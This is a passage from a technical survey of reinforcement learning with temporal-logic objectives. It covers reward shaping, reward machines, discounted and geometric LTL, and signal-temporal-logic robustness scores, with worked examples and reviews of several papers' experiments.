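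- With the second, it picks up the key and reaches the exit with probability 0.3, and otherwise falls into the pit before it has the key.

If the potentials keep their values at the end of the episode, the first option earns 1 and the second earns 0.3 · (1 + 2) = 0.9, so the agent chooses the first, which never satisfies the formula. With a potential of 0 at the end of every episode, the options earn the correct values, 0 and 0.3.

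The shaping term must also use the right discount factor when discounting depends on the state. In the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, a step from x to x′ has the discount factor Γ(x), so the shaping term must be Γ(x)Φ(x′) − Φ(x). With any other factor, the positive and negative Φ(x′) terms from consecutive steps have different weights and don't cancel.

The discount factor in a shaping term is easy to get wrong, and *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) is an example. Its scheme gives a reward of 1 for each accepting visit and discounts only those visits, like the biased discount of Hahn and colleagues. The printed shaping term uses the next state's discount factor, but the return uses the current state's. Taken literally, this leaves a remainder each time the automaton enters or leaves an accepting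 state, and the remainder can be as large as one acceptance reward. Using the current state's factor in the shaping term removes the remainder.

More seriously, a scheme that doesn't discount waiting can favor a policy that never satisfies the formula over one that sometimes does. If a run stops accepting, the cumulative discount stops shrinking, so the agent keeps the potential of the state where it is stuck. In the key-and-exit task with γ = 0.99, success is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 if the automaton accepts on every step after the robot reaches the exit. Suppose "has key" has a potential of 50. Before shaping subtracts the same starting potential from both policies, one that succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise enters a failure state with potential 0 earns 40, while one that always picks up the key and then gets stuck earns 50.

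Bagatella and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the shaped rewards is also optimal for the original ones if the product of its discounts tends to 0, which requires the run to accept infinitely often. They note that this condition can fail in random environments but holds for the optimal policies in their tasks. Discounting every step, as Bozkurt and colleagues do, restores the cancellation in all cases.

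### Choosing the potential

The simplest potential is minus the number of automaton transitions still needed for acceptance. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) counts these transitions along the shortest accepting path, for tasks such as visiting regions A, B and C in order.

The idea is older than its use with temporal logic. One of the test problems of Ng and colleagues, as Klassen describes it, was a grid in which the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was

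Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) · t,

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag therefore raises the potential by a fifth of t. The record of collected flags plays the part of the automaton.

Using the negative distance to acceptance as the potential causes a problem when failure ends the episode. An agent two transitions from acceptance has a potential of −2, and the potential at the end must be 0, so the step into failure earns an extra reward of +2. The extra rewards still cancel over the whole run, but a new agent first learns that failure is rewarded. Positive potentials that rise towards acceptance avoid this, because failure then lowers the potential to 0.

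Another method treats the automaton as a small environment in which the agent can pick any transition. It computes the value of each automaton state by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from its best successor until the values converge. Alberto Camacho, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues developed this method for finite-run tasks in work published from 2019 onwards. With ordinary discounting, states nearer to acceptance get higher values. But if the scheme discounts only accepting visits, every state from which acceptance is possible gets the same value, so the potential no longer indicates progress toward acceptance.

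Bagatella and colleagues solve this by assuming that the automaton moves at random. They turn it into a *Markov reward process*, which is an MDP without choices, and compute how much reward each state leads to on average. At first they assume that all transitions the automaton allows from a state are equally likely. For the key-and-exit task with an added fire that causes failure, again with γ = 0.99, the two methods give:

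| Automaton state | Agent picks the transitions | Transitions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| start | 100 | 25 |
| has key | 100 | 50 |
| done | 100 | 100 |
| failed | 0 | 0 |

From "has key", the automaton can stay, accept or fail. Staying carries no penalty, so only the even odds of success and failure matter, which gives the state a value of 50. From the start, the agent is equally likely to get the key or fail, which gives the start a value of 25. Picking up the key therefore adds a bonus of 25, reaching the exit with it adds 50, and entering the fire with it brings a penalty of 50. In the middle column, the agent learns to avoid the fire but gets no reward for picking up the key.

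During training, the method counts the transitions that occur and combines these counts with the initial assumption, a Dirichlet prior that works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. A parameter α sets the number of imaginary observations, and the paper uses 1,000 for small grids and 100,000 for robot simulations. An estimate from the real counts alone would be useless at the start, because it would give every state a value of 0 until the first acceptance.

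Some automata have no failure state, so every state eventually leads to acceptance and has a value of 100, even with random transitions. Bagatella and colleagues add an imaginary failure state, reachable from every state, so that the values differ.

Updating the potential complicates the theory, because the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses this in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and describes the relation between the speed of adaptation and the stability of the learner as unresolved. Bagatella and colleagues also acknowledge that their changing rewards might cause trouble in very random environments, especially for algorithms that reuse old data.

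### Replaying experience with a reward machine

An agent can also use the automaton without extra reward. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the reward machines from the previous section. Learning algorithms usually treat the reward as a black box, but someone has to program it, and a reward machine gives the learner access to that program.

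The later paper *Reward Machines* (2020) uses this for *counterfactual experiences*. Suppose the robot walks onto the exit without the key. The machine stays in its start state and gives no reward. But the learner has the machine's rules, so it can compute that the same step with the key would have completed the task, and update its estimates for that case too. After every action, the learner makes one update for each state of the machine, so the 47-state automaton of the nursery task would give 47 updates per step.

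These extra experiences are accurate because the environment's response depends only on its own state and the action, and the machine's response follows from known rules. The method leaves the rewards unchanged, so there are no added terms that need to cancel, and Q-learning with counterfactual experiences still converges to an optimal policy.

The method has two limitations, which Bagatella and colleagues discuss for a version that works with LTL. It works only with algorithms that can learn from actions another policy chose. It can also generate combinations of environment and automaton states that never occur, such as standing in the fire while the automaton is still in its start state. These combinations don't affect the rest of a Q-value table, but a neural network generalizes from them and may learn worse.

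### What the experiments show

Bagatella and colleagues compared their method, DRL², with three alternatives: counterfactual replay, a potential that favours rarely visited automaton states, and learning without any help. They used Q-learning on three kinds of grid task, each at three levels of difficulty.

In the first, the agent had to follow a corridor one cell wide for 7, 9 or 11 steps, and leaving the corridor violated the formula. Episodes allowed only 10 steps more than the minimum. DRL² had a clear advantage because it penalizes the first step out of the corridor, while the potential based on visits does so only after many failures. Counterfactual replay can treat a failure as if it hadn't happened, but it doesn't discourage the agent from leaving the corridor again.

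The second task was to visit a row of zones in order, each 7 cells wide, within 70 steps. Reaching the third zone takes at least 18 moves from the start, and reaching the fourth takes at least 25. The third task was to repeat a circuit of two, three or four zones forever while avoiding the centre. In both tasks, the advantage of DRL² grew as the tasks became longer. The paper also reports gains for simulated robots trained with a deep-learning algorithm, but those results are noisier. On the simpler robot tasks, DRL² was only competitive with the best alternative.

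When the researchers moved the zones closer to the start, counterfactual replay fully caught up with DRL². This suggests that replay is enough when the agent often passes through the relevant places by chance, and that shaping helps when those places are far away. Among the other potentials tested, value iteration did well on some tasks and worse on others, and the estimate from real counts alone generally did badly.

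A much simpler change, giving a reward of −1 instead of 0 on every step without acceptance, matched DRL² on the corridor task. All Q-values start at 0, so every action the agent tries soon looks worse than the actions it hasn't tried, and it explores systematically. This fits Wiewiora's result that shaping works through the starting values. On the circuit task, however, the change did worse than plain learning.

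These experiments are good evidence that a potential can speed up exploration, but only weak evidence that it is safe. The main grids are deterministic and their optimal policies satisfy the formula with certainty, so the stuck-with-the-key problem can't affect the best policy. The researchers also reran the medium grid tasks with a 10% chance at each step that the environment would repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same.

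### Rewards for accepting sets not yet visited

Rewards are also sparse for a patrol such as "visit office 1 and office 2 again and again" because an ordinary Büchi automaton has a single accepting set, so it has to fix an order for the offices and accept once per round. A *generalized* Büchi automaton has several accepting sets, here one for each office, and accepts a run that visits every set infinitely often.

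Hasanbeig and colleagues introduced *accepting-frontier* rewards for such automata. The frontier lists the accepting sets that the agent has not yet visited in the current round. When the agent visits one of these sets, it earns a reward and the set is removed from the list. When the list is empty, it is refilled and a new round begins. The robot can visit the offices in any order and earns two rewards per round instead of one.

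In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio point out that the original function does not record past visits in the state. In the corridor between the offices, the agent can't tell which office it should visit next, and the same move sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't. They add one bit of memory per accepting set. With n sets, this multiplies the number of automaton states by up to 2ⁿ − 1, or 3 for two offices and 1,023 for ten.

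Accepting-frontier rewards replace the acceptance reward. They are not potential-based and never cancel, so the total depends on how often the agent earns them. As with a fixed reward for every accepting visit, the agent may therefore prefer a fast patrol that risks permanent failure to a slow one that always succeeds, however high γ is.

Oura and colleagues show that their method can learn an optimal policy when γ is close enough to 1. But they count a formula as satisfied when its satisfaction probability is above 0, so the gamble also counts as success. The rewards help an agent find a way to complete the patrol, but don't ensure that it finds the most reliable one.

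*Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (2021) rewards the agent for reaching new automaton states. It assigns a positive potential to unvisited states and 0 to visited ones, and cites the theorem of Ng and colleagues to argue that the optimal policies stay the same. But a state's potential changes once the agent visits it. If the state counts as unvisited when the agent arrives and as visited when it leaves, the agent gains the potential on arrival but doesn't lose it on departure. It then keeps a bonus for every new state, so a policy that visits many states and fails can earn more than it should. The terms cancel only if the learner subtracts the same potential on departure that it added on arrival.

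### Shaping tasks that never end

Discounting is poorly suited to tasks that go on forever, and the previous section described translations that use the long-run average reward instead. Shaping is even simpler with average reward because there is no discount factor. The extra reward is Φ(next state) − Φ(state), which adds up over n steps to the last potential minus the first. If the potentials are bounded, this sum divided by n tends to 0 as n grows, so shaping doesn't change the average reward of any policy.

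*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this result in which the potential may also depend on the action. The learner then has to add the potential back to its learned value before it picks the best action. Unlike the other work in this section, the paper defines the goal with an ordinary reward and uses the formula only as advice about how to earn it. For example, a cleaning robot earns rewards for finding rubbish, and the advice is "always stay where you can see a human", because people tend to drop things.

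The potential is high for every state-action pair from which the agent can be certain of following the advice. All other pairs get a lower potential, such as the negative of the distance to the nearest good state. Finding the high-potential pairs exactly requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

They compared shaping with learning without shaping and with *shielding*, which blocks every action that breaks the advice. In one test, the advice was to stay in the kitchen. When only the kitchen needed cleaning, the shielded robot did well from the start, the shaped robot soon caught up, and both learned much faster than the robot without advice. When parts of the corridor also needed cleaning, the shielded robot never discovered this, while the shaped robot learned to clean both areas. Each learning curve was an average over 100 runs.

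A cart-pole test gave a similar result. The cart earned rewards at positions between −2.4 and 2.4, and shaping and shielding both helped greatly when the advice gave that range. When the advice wrongly gave −2 to 2, shielding restricted the cart too much, and the cart earned less than it did with shaping. Because a potential-based bonus lets the agent overrule bad advice, it can't guarantee that the agent follows good advice. It therefore can't replace a shield when breaking the rule even once during training would be unacceptable.

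### When the shortest path is blocked

A potential computed from the automaton alone contains no information about the environment, and can point the agent towards a dead end. Suppose a robot can reach the top floor in two ways. It can call the lift and ride it, which takes two automaton transitions, or it can fetch a key, unlock the stairs and climb them, which takes three. The lift is out of order, so the robot can call it but never ride it. Let the potential be minus the distance to acceptance, with γ = 0.99:

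| First move | Potential before and after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Call the lift | −2 to −1 | 1.01 |
| Fetch the key | −2 to −2 | 0.02 |
| Do nothing | −2 to −2 | 0.02 |

Fetching the key earns no more than doing nothing, because the route by lift still looks at least as short as the route by stairs. Once the robot has called the lift, the distance stays at 1 until the robot reaches the top, so it earns no progress bonus for fetching the key or unlocking the stairs.

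The theorem still holds. Over an endless run without success, the extra rewards add up to 2 whether the robot calls the lift or stands still. But the robot gets 1.01 as soon as it calls the lift, and it has to learn from experience that the call gains nothing overall. Until then, it may explore less than it would have without shaping.

The updates in DRL² don't necessarily fix this. Suppose the automaton can only stay in the state "lift called", accept or fail. DRL² initially treats acceptance and failure as equally likely. If the robot waits there for 10,000 steps, the estimated probability of staying rises towards 1, and the other two shrink in proportion. Waiting isn't discounted, so the state's value depends only on the ratio between those two, which is still one to one. The state therefore keeps half the value of success, however long the robot waits. Bagatella and colleagues say more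 generally that their initial assumption could mislead the agent for particular tasks and layouts.

A misleading potential did little harm in at least one small test. Jiang and colleagues used a 6-by-6 grid with a reward of 100 in one cell and advised the agent to move only down or right. They then added a wall, so that an agent directly above it could not reach the reward by following the advice. Shielding failed to reach the best average reward, but shaping still did better than learning without advice. However, the advice was still good elsewhere in the grid, whereas in the lift example the potential is wrong about the first decision.

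### What shaping leaves unchanged

Even a perfect potential preserves only the optimum of the *surrogate objective*, the learnable reward that stands in for the satisfaction probability. In the two-route example with γ = 0.99, the discounted score is 0.8 for the risky route and about 0.50 for the patient one. If "seeking" has a potential of 0.5, shaping lowers these scores to 0.3 and about 0. The risky route still scores higher by the same margin, although the patient route satisfies F goal with certainty. Shaping can only help the agent find the wrong route sooner, and it can hardly do that here because the automaton for F goal has no intermediate stage to reward.

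Shaping also doesn't make a formula PAC-learnable. The learner knows the formula and sees the labels, so it could compute every shaping reward from unshaped data. The impossibility theorem therefore covers algorithms that use shaping, and the same is true of counterfactual replay. In the two environments with one rare exit, each failed attempt leaves the automaton in the same state and produces the same shaping reward in both, so the lower bound on the number of samples doesn't change.

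Shaping reduces the number of samples an agent needs to find the informative parts of the environment, but the theorem holds even for a learner that has a generative model and so doesn't have to search for them.

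## Discounting the temporal operators

Automaton-based rewards discount the rewards but leave the formula's meaning unchanged, so the rewards match the formula only if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Another approach is to discount the logic itself. "Eventually reach the goal" then means something like "reach the goal, the sooner the better", and a learner can optimize exactly that. Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL (GLTL), in which operators expire at random. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a logic in which later events affect a run's score less.

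### Operators that expire

GLTL attaches a survival probability μ to each F, G and U. At every step the operator survives with probability μ and otherwise expires, so its lifetime has a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/(1−μ) steps, or 100 steps for μ = 0.99. An F that expires before its event happens counts as failed, and a G that expires before any violation counts as kept. For a U b, b has to become true before the operator expires. (The 2017 paper uses μ for survival in its definitions but for expiry in its construction tables. Below, μ always means survival.)

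The ordinary automaton for G safe has two states. It stays in "checking" while it reads "safe" and moves to "failed" at the first violation, so it can never confirm that the formula holds. For G_μ safe, we add a third state, "kept", which the automaton enters when the operator expires:

| Current state | Reads "safe" | Reads "not safe" |
|---|---|---|
| checking (start) | kept with probability 1−μ, otherwise checking | failed |
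| kept | kept | kept |
| failed | failed | failed |

If the first violation comes after n safe readings, the operator is still active with probability μⁿ, so the run satisfies the formula with probability 1−μⁿ. In the automaton for F_μ goal, reading "goal" leads to success, and every other reading leads to failure with probability 1−μ. A run that first reaches the goal after n steps therefore satisfies the formula with probability μⁿ.

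Littman and colleagues call these automata specification MDPs because their transitions are random. The learner runs one alongside the environment and receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in success, so the expected reward is the probability of satisfying the GLTL formula.

A random lifetime needs no step counter, so the automaton for F_μ goal has only three states, while the one for F≤161 goal has 164. The best action also doesn't depend on how long the operator has been active, because the operator's chance of expiring is the same at every step. If the agent in the two-route example can switch routes, it therefore has no reason to wait and then gamble just before the deadline.

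### Why expiry makes formulas learnable

Littman and colleagues motivate GLTL with a safety example similar to the earlier fire examples. The agent has two actions for staying in a good state, and each may have a small chance of failing. Under G good, any such chance lowers an action's satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.

Now replace G with G_μ, and let V be the score of an action that fails with probability f at each step. With probability 1−μ the operator expires and the agent succeeds. Otherwise, the agent avoids failure with probability 1−f and is back where it started. This gives

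V = (1−μ) + μ(1−f)V, so V = (1−μ) / (1−μ+μf).

At μ = 0.99, a failure probability of 0.0001 lowers the score only from 1 to 0.990. More generally, a change in f changes the score by at most μ/(1−μ) times as much, or 99 times for μ = 0.99. (The paper gives a looser bound of 1/(1−μ)².)

A learner can now tell in advance how many samples it needs. Suppose it knows that one of the two actions never fails, but not which one. Choosing the wrong action is worse by 0.05 only if that action fails with a probability of at least about 0.00053. The learner can try one action 5,634 times, switch to the other if it sees a failure, and otherwise keep the first. If the action it tries has a failure probability that large, the learner will see no failures at most 5% of the time. The number 5,634 depends on the tolerances and on μ, but not on the environment.

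Yang and colleagues used their continuity test to prove that every GLTL formula with fixed parameters is PAC-learnable. Their proof relies on a step at which all the formula's operators expire together, because nothing after that step can affect the score. If each operator expires with probability 0.01 per step, keeping the error to at most 0.01 this way gives a horizon of 459 steps for one operator, about 46,000 for two and 4.6 million for three. These horizons can be much longer than necessary. For "recharge again and again", which has two operators, about 660 steps are enough for the same error, because under Yang and colleagues' semantics its truth is settled once G has expired and F has then expired too.

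### Scoring runs by degree

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, introduced discounted LTL to measure how well software or hardware satisfies a specification, instead of only whether it does. A run gets a score between 0 and 1, which is lower the longer an "eventually" takes. They allow any set of discounting functions and prove that model checking remains decidable. Alur and colleagues use only exponential discounting, with a factor λ below 1 on every temporal operator:

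- F_λ a scores λⁿ if a first becomes true after n steps, and 0 if it never does.
- G_λ a scores 1−λⁿ if a first becomes false after n steps, and 1 if it never does.
- X_λ a scores λ if a is true at the next step, and 0 otherwise.
- "Not φ" scores 1 minus the score of φ, "or" takes the higher of two scores and "and" takes the lower.

For a single F or G, these values equal the GLTL probabilities when λ = μ. The two logics differ when a formula combines operators. Littman and colleagues' construction gives each operator in a conjunction its own independent lifetime, so the probabilities multiply. For a run that reaches the goal after 50 steps with μ = 0.99, F goal scores 0.605 but F goal ∧ F goal scores 0.366, although the two formulas are equivalent in LTL. Discounted LTL scores both formulas 0.605.

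Each operator in a nested formula can have its own discount factor. For F_λ₁ G_λ₂ up, an unbroken stretch of "up" that starts after n steps and lasts m steps scores λ₁ⁿ(1−λ₂ᵐ), and the run gets the score of its best stretch. λ₁ controls how soon the pendulum should be upright, and λ₂ controls how long it should stay there. For "recharge again and again", the same expression scores each gap without charging, and the run gets 1 minus the highest gap score.

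### Which discounted formulas are tractable

Alur and colleagues summarize what is possible in finite environments as follows:

| Objective | Memory an optimal policy may need | Optimal policy when the probabilities are known | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LTL | finite | algorithm exists | impossible |
| Discounted LTL, one shared factor | finite | algorithm exists | possible |
| Discounted LTL, several factors | infinite | open problem | possible |

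The open problem in the last row is to find an exactly optimal policy when the probabilities are known. PAC learning can still be possible, even though learning seems harder, because it requires only a near-optimal policy.

Alur and colleagues show that using several discount factors can require infinite memory. In their example, an agent waits in a start state for a random number of steps, w, then enters a room labelled a, which it can leave at any time for a final state labelled b. The formula F_λ₁ G_λ₂ a ∧ F_λ₂ b rewards both a long stay in the room and an early arrival at b. Since "and" takes the lower score, the agent should leave when the two scores are about equal. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, this means staying about 69 steps if w = 0, 127 if w = 10 and 475 if w = 50. The best stay keeps growing with w, which has no upper limit, so no finite memory is enough. If both factors are 0.99,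 the best stay is about 69 steps for every w.

Their PAC algorithm works with any number of discount factors. Like the general proof for continuous objectives, it cuts runs off at a horizon T and treats every history separately, so it isn't practical. If the largest factor is 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T is 459. Unlike Yang and colleagues' horizon for GLTL, T doesn't grow with the number of operators.

When all the temporal operators share one discount factor λ, Alur and colleagues can translate the formula into a reward machine. For F_λ goal, the machine gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1−λ on every step from then on. If the agent reaches the goal after n steps, the discounted rewards add up to λⁿ. For G_λ safe, the machine gives 1−λ on every step until the first violation and 0 afterwards. For a negated formula, it gives 1−λ minus the original reward on each step.

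"Or" is harder because the combined machine's rewards must add up to the higher of two totals, and which total is higher can depend on how the run continues. The combined machine runs the machines for both parts and records which total is ahead and by how much. After n steps, future rewards can add at most λⁿ to either total. Once the lead reaches λⁿ, the lower total can't overtake the higher one, so the combined machine stops tracking it. Alur and colleagues prove that only finitely many values of the lead, measured relative to λⁿ, can occur. They handle "eventually φ" in the same way, as "φ now, or φ after one step, or φ after two steps", and so on.

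In every environment, a policy that is optimal for these rewards is also optimal for the discounted formula, and any algorithm for discounted rewards can be used to search for it. The proof that no such translation exists for ordinary reachability does not apply here, because the discounted formula is a different objective.

Almagor and colleagues show that adding an operator to the logic that averages two scores makes some problems undecidable. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) combines discounting with such operators and aims for near-optimal schedules instead of optimal ones.

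### Early success against certain success

In the two-route example, the risky route scores 0.8μ for F_μ goal, because the operator has to survive one step. On the patient route, the operator has to survive each step, after which the agent reaches the goal with probability p or tries again. Its score V therefore satisfies

V = μ[p + (1−p)V], so V = μp / (1 − μ(1−p)).

This is greater than 0.8μ exactly when

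1−μ < 0.2p / (0.8(1−p)).

The same condition applies to the discount factor γ in Bozkurt and colleagues' automaton-based rewards. For p = 0.01, the threshold of about 0.9975 corresponds to a mean lifetime of 396 steps, although the patient route takes only 100 steps on average. A fixed deadline of 161 steps was enough to favour the patient route, but a random deadline with the same mean is not, because it often comes early and lowers the patient route's score to about 0.62.

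The required lifetime also depends on how good the risky route is. If that route succeeds with probability q, the mean lifetime must exceed q(1−p)/(p(1−q)). For p = 0.01, this gives:

| Success probability of the risky route | Mean lifetime needed, in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 |
| 0.8 | 396 |
| 0.95 | 1,881 |
| 0.99 | 9,801 |

The closer the risky route comes to certain success, the longer the operator must last for the remaining difference to outweigh the delay.

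### Late failures

For G safe, discounting gives late failures little weight, much as a fixed deadline does. At μ = 0.99, the policy that fails with probability 0.001 at each step scores 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.91, although its true satisfaction probability is 0. It again scores higher than the policy that fails immediately with probability 0.15 and is otherwise safe forever. The second policy scores higher only when the operator's mean lifetime exceeds about 176 steps.

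As with fixed deadlines, the score is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability for "eventually" and an upper bound for "always". For nested formulas it can be too high or too low. For example, when the goal is F G up and both factors are 0.99, a pendulum that is upright after 10 steps, stays up for 300 and then falls permanently scores 0.86. One that takes 30 steps to get upright and then stays up forever scores only 0.74. Raising the factor for F to 0.999 corrects the order, with scores of 0.94 and 0.97, but the reward-machine translation does not apply to a formula with two different factors.

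For "recharge again and again", a late failure may not affect the discounted LTL score at all. With both discount factors at 0.99, a robot that charges on every tenth step forever scores about 0.91, because its worst gap is the first one, of nine steps. A robot that does the same for 500 steps and then never charges again gets the same score, because its endless final gap starts so late that it counts for less than the first. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* notes more generally that discounting gives priority to a system's early behaviour.

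### When a higher discount factor doesn't help

Some μ below 1 gives the right answer for the two routes, but there may be no such value for a formula with conjunctions. Alur and colleagues consider the contradictory formula G_λ a ∧ F_λ ¬a, which requires a to be always true and also false at some time. An agent that keeps a true for k steps and then makes it false scores the lower of 1−λᵏ and λᵏ. At λ = 0.99, the best k is 69, which scores almost 0.5 even though the task is impossible. At λ = 0.999, the best k is 693, and the score is again almost 0.5.

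The same effect can make an agent choose the wrong policy. Suppose the formula is G safe ∧ F goal and the agent has two options:

- With the first, it reaches a safe goal in one step with probability 0.4. Otherwise it ends up in a place that is safe but has no way to the goal.
- With the second, it can wait safely for as long as it likes, but the only goal it can reach is in the fire.

The first option's true probability of satisfying the formula is 0.4, and the second's is 0. In discounted LTL with a single discount factor λ, the first option scores 0.4λ. With the second, the agent can wait until staying safe and reaching the goal have about equal scores and then walk into the fire, which scores nearly 0.5 when λ is close to 1. The agent prefers the second option for every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

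GLTL has the same problem under Littman and colleagues' construction. The agent can see when an operator has expired, so it can wait for G to expire and then walk into the fire. It succeeds if F has not expired by then, which happens almost half the time when both operators have the same survival probability close to 1.

In discounted LTL, giving safety a longer time scale than reaching the goal solves the problem in this environment. With λ = 0.99 for F and 0.9999 for G, the second option scores only about 0.03. But this again requires two different discount factors, so the user loses the guarantee, available with a shared factor, that a finite-memory optimal policy exists.

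GLTL also has a problem with nested operators, whose meaning Alur and colleagues call unclear. Under the 2017 construction tables, a robot that never charges satisfies "recharge again and again" (G F charge) with probability 0.497 if each operator expires with probability 0.01 per step. The formula counts as satisfied if G expires before F, even though the robot has never charged, and as failed otherwise. The formal semantics that Yang and colleagues published in 2023 give this robot a score of 0, because F must still come true after G expires. But those semantics give F F goal and F goal different scores. For a goal reached after one step, the scores are 0.9999 and 0.99, while the 2017 tables give 0.99 for both.

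### Impatience and the choice of time scale

Defenders of discounting can reply that many users do want a robot to finish soon. Discounting also distinguishes between policies when failure is unavoidable. If every policy eventually enters the fire, each satisfies G safe with probability 0, so the undiscounted formula ranks them equally. With discounting at μ = 0.99, a policy that fails with probability 0.001 per step scores 0.91, while one that fails with probability 0.1 per step scores 0.09. Alur and colleagues regard this preference for delaying failure as desirable.

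A second argument is that the meaning of a discounted formula doesn't depend on the environment's transition probabilities. In the earlier example, no single penalty for touching a bad state worked at every slip probability. The formula ¬bad U_μ goal ranks the two options correctly at every slip probability below 1, as the undiscounted formula does.

Littman and colleagues also tried GLTL on a grid of 25 cells, where the agent had to reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then reach a green cell. The combined MDP had 98 states. With a partial blue wall between red and green, the optimal policy went around the wall to reach red, then straight through it to green, since the ban on blue applied only until the agent reached red. This shows that the logic can express rules that change partway through a task. But the researchers solved the combined MDP directly, so the test doesn't measure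 how many samples a learner would need.

The main objection is that the user has to choose a time scale, which an ordinary LTL formula doesn't require. The choice of μ determines how much reliability the robot gives up for speed, and even a user who wants the robot to be quick may not know how much to give up. The choice also depends on how often the robot acts. With μ = 0.99 and one decision per second, an operator lasts 100 seconds on average. If the controller is upgraded to ten decisions per second and the formula stays the same, the average falls to 10 seconds. Keeping the original time scale requires raising μ to about 0.999.

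## Scoring how strongly a formula is satisfied

Discounting scores a run by when events happen, but a run can also be scored by distance. A robot that clears an obstacle by two metres then scores higher than one that clears it by two centimetres, and a robot that stops just short of the goal scores higher than one that never sets out. The learner therefore gets some credit for a near miss, which it would not get if the formula were scored only as true or false.

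### From labels to margins

A labelling function gives the learner the truth value of "near the obstacle" but not the distance. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals, keeps such numerical information. Its basic statements, called predicates, are inequalities such as "the distance to the obstacle is more than 1 metre". Each predicate has a margin, here the distance minus 1, which is positive when the predicate is true and negative when it is false. The temporal operators usually have time windows. For example, F[0,7] means "at some time from 0 to 7".

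The *robustness score* of a run combines these margins:

- "Not φ" reverses the sign of φ's score.
- "φ and ψ" takes the lower of the two scores, and "φ or ψ" takes the higher.
- "Always φ" takes the lowest score that φ has at any time in the window, and "eventually φ" takes the highest.
- For "φ until ψ", each step in the window gets the lower of ψ's score at that step and φ's lowest score before it. The run gets the best of these values.

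A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. The size of the score shows how large a disturbance the verdict can survive. If a run scores 0.2 and a disturbance changes every margin by less than 0.2, the run still satisfies the formula. (This is unrelated to stability under model error, which some papers also call robustness.)

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) proposed truncated LTL (TLTL) for robot learning. TLTL uses the same rules but scores finite runs of any length and doesn't require time windows. The paper's example is a robot that puts a beer in the fridge. If time windows were required, the designer would have to guess how long it takes to open the door, and the task would be impossible if the guess were too short for the robot's motors.

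Suppose a robot must stay more than 1 metre from an obstacle and get within 0.5 metres of a goal. On a five-step run, the margins in metres are:

| Step | Distance to obstacle | Obstacle margin | Distance to goal | Goal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.9 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

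"Always clear of the obstacle" scores 0.2, the lowest obstacle margin. "Eventually at the goal" scores 0.3, the highest goal margin. The whole formula scores the lower of the two, 0.2. If the run had ended at step 3, the formula would have scored −0.3, because the robot would have missed the goal region by 30 centimetres.

Finite runs change the meaning of some formulas, as they do in LTLf. For "eventually always at the goal", each stretch from some step to the end of the run has a lowest margin, and the score is the highest of these. This always equals the margin at the last step, because every stretch includes that step and one stretch consists of it alone. In the first test task of Li and colleagues, this part of the formula therefore rewards the robot only for where it is when the episode ends.

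### What the minimum hides

The score of 0.2 in the example depends on one predicate at one moment, so it would still be 0.2 if the robot had ended exactly at the centre of the goal. This effect, called *masking*, also applies to failures. A robot that enters a forbidden zone to a depth of half a metre for one step gets the same "always" score as a robot that spends the whole run at that depth, because further violations of the same depth don't lower the score.

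Li and colleagues regard this as partly an advantage, because the agent works on whichever part of the formula currently limits the score. But the choice of units affects which part that is. Suppose one run has an obstacle margin of 0.2 metres and a battery margin of 0.1, measured as a fraction of full charge. A second run has margins of 0.15 and 0.3. The first run scores 0.1 and the second 0.15. If the designer measures the battery in per cent instead, the first run scores 0.2 and the second still scores 0.15, which reverses the ranking.

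Changing the units can change what the agent tries to improve, even though it can't change the sign of a score. One of Li and colleagues' robot tasks involved both a gripper position, which ranged from 0 to 100, and distances to a toaster, so they had to rescale the margins by hand to match. They warn that otherwise the agent may put all its effort into one part of the task.

### Paying the score at the end of an episode

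Li and colleagues give the agent the TLTL score as a single reward when the episode ends. They use a policy search method that runs the current policy several times, gives each run a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and fits a new policy to the weighted runs. The method needs only one number per run, so the score can depend on the whole history.

They first tested this on a simulated arm with three joints, against two hand-written rewards. One assigned fixed values to reaching goals and hitting obstacles, and the other was based on distances. For reaching one goal, a well-tuned distance reward did about as well as the TLTL score. For visiting three goals in order, the TLTL score did considerably better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed rewards. However, the researchers compared the policies by their average TLTL score, which favours the method trained on it,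 rather than by how often the policies satisfied the formula.

A real Baxter robot had to put bread in a toaster and open its gripper at the right moment. After 80 rounds of training, each with ten runs of about six seconds, it succeeded in all ten test trials. With a hand-tuned reward, it never learned when to open the gripper. The result is encouraging, but a policy with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten trials about 6% of the time.

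### A high average with many failures

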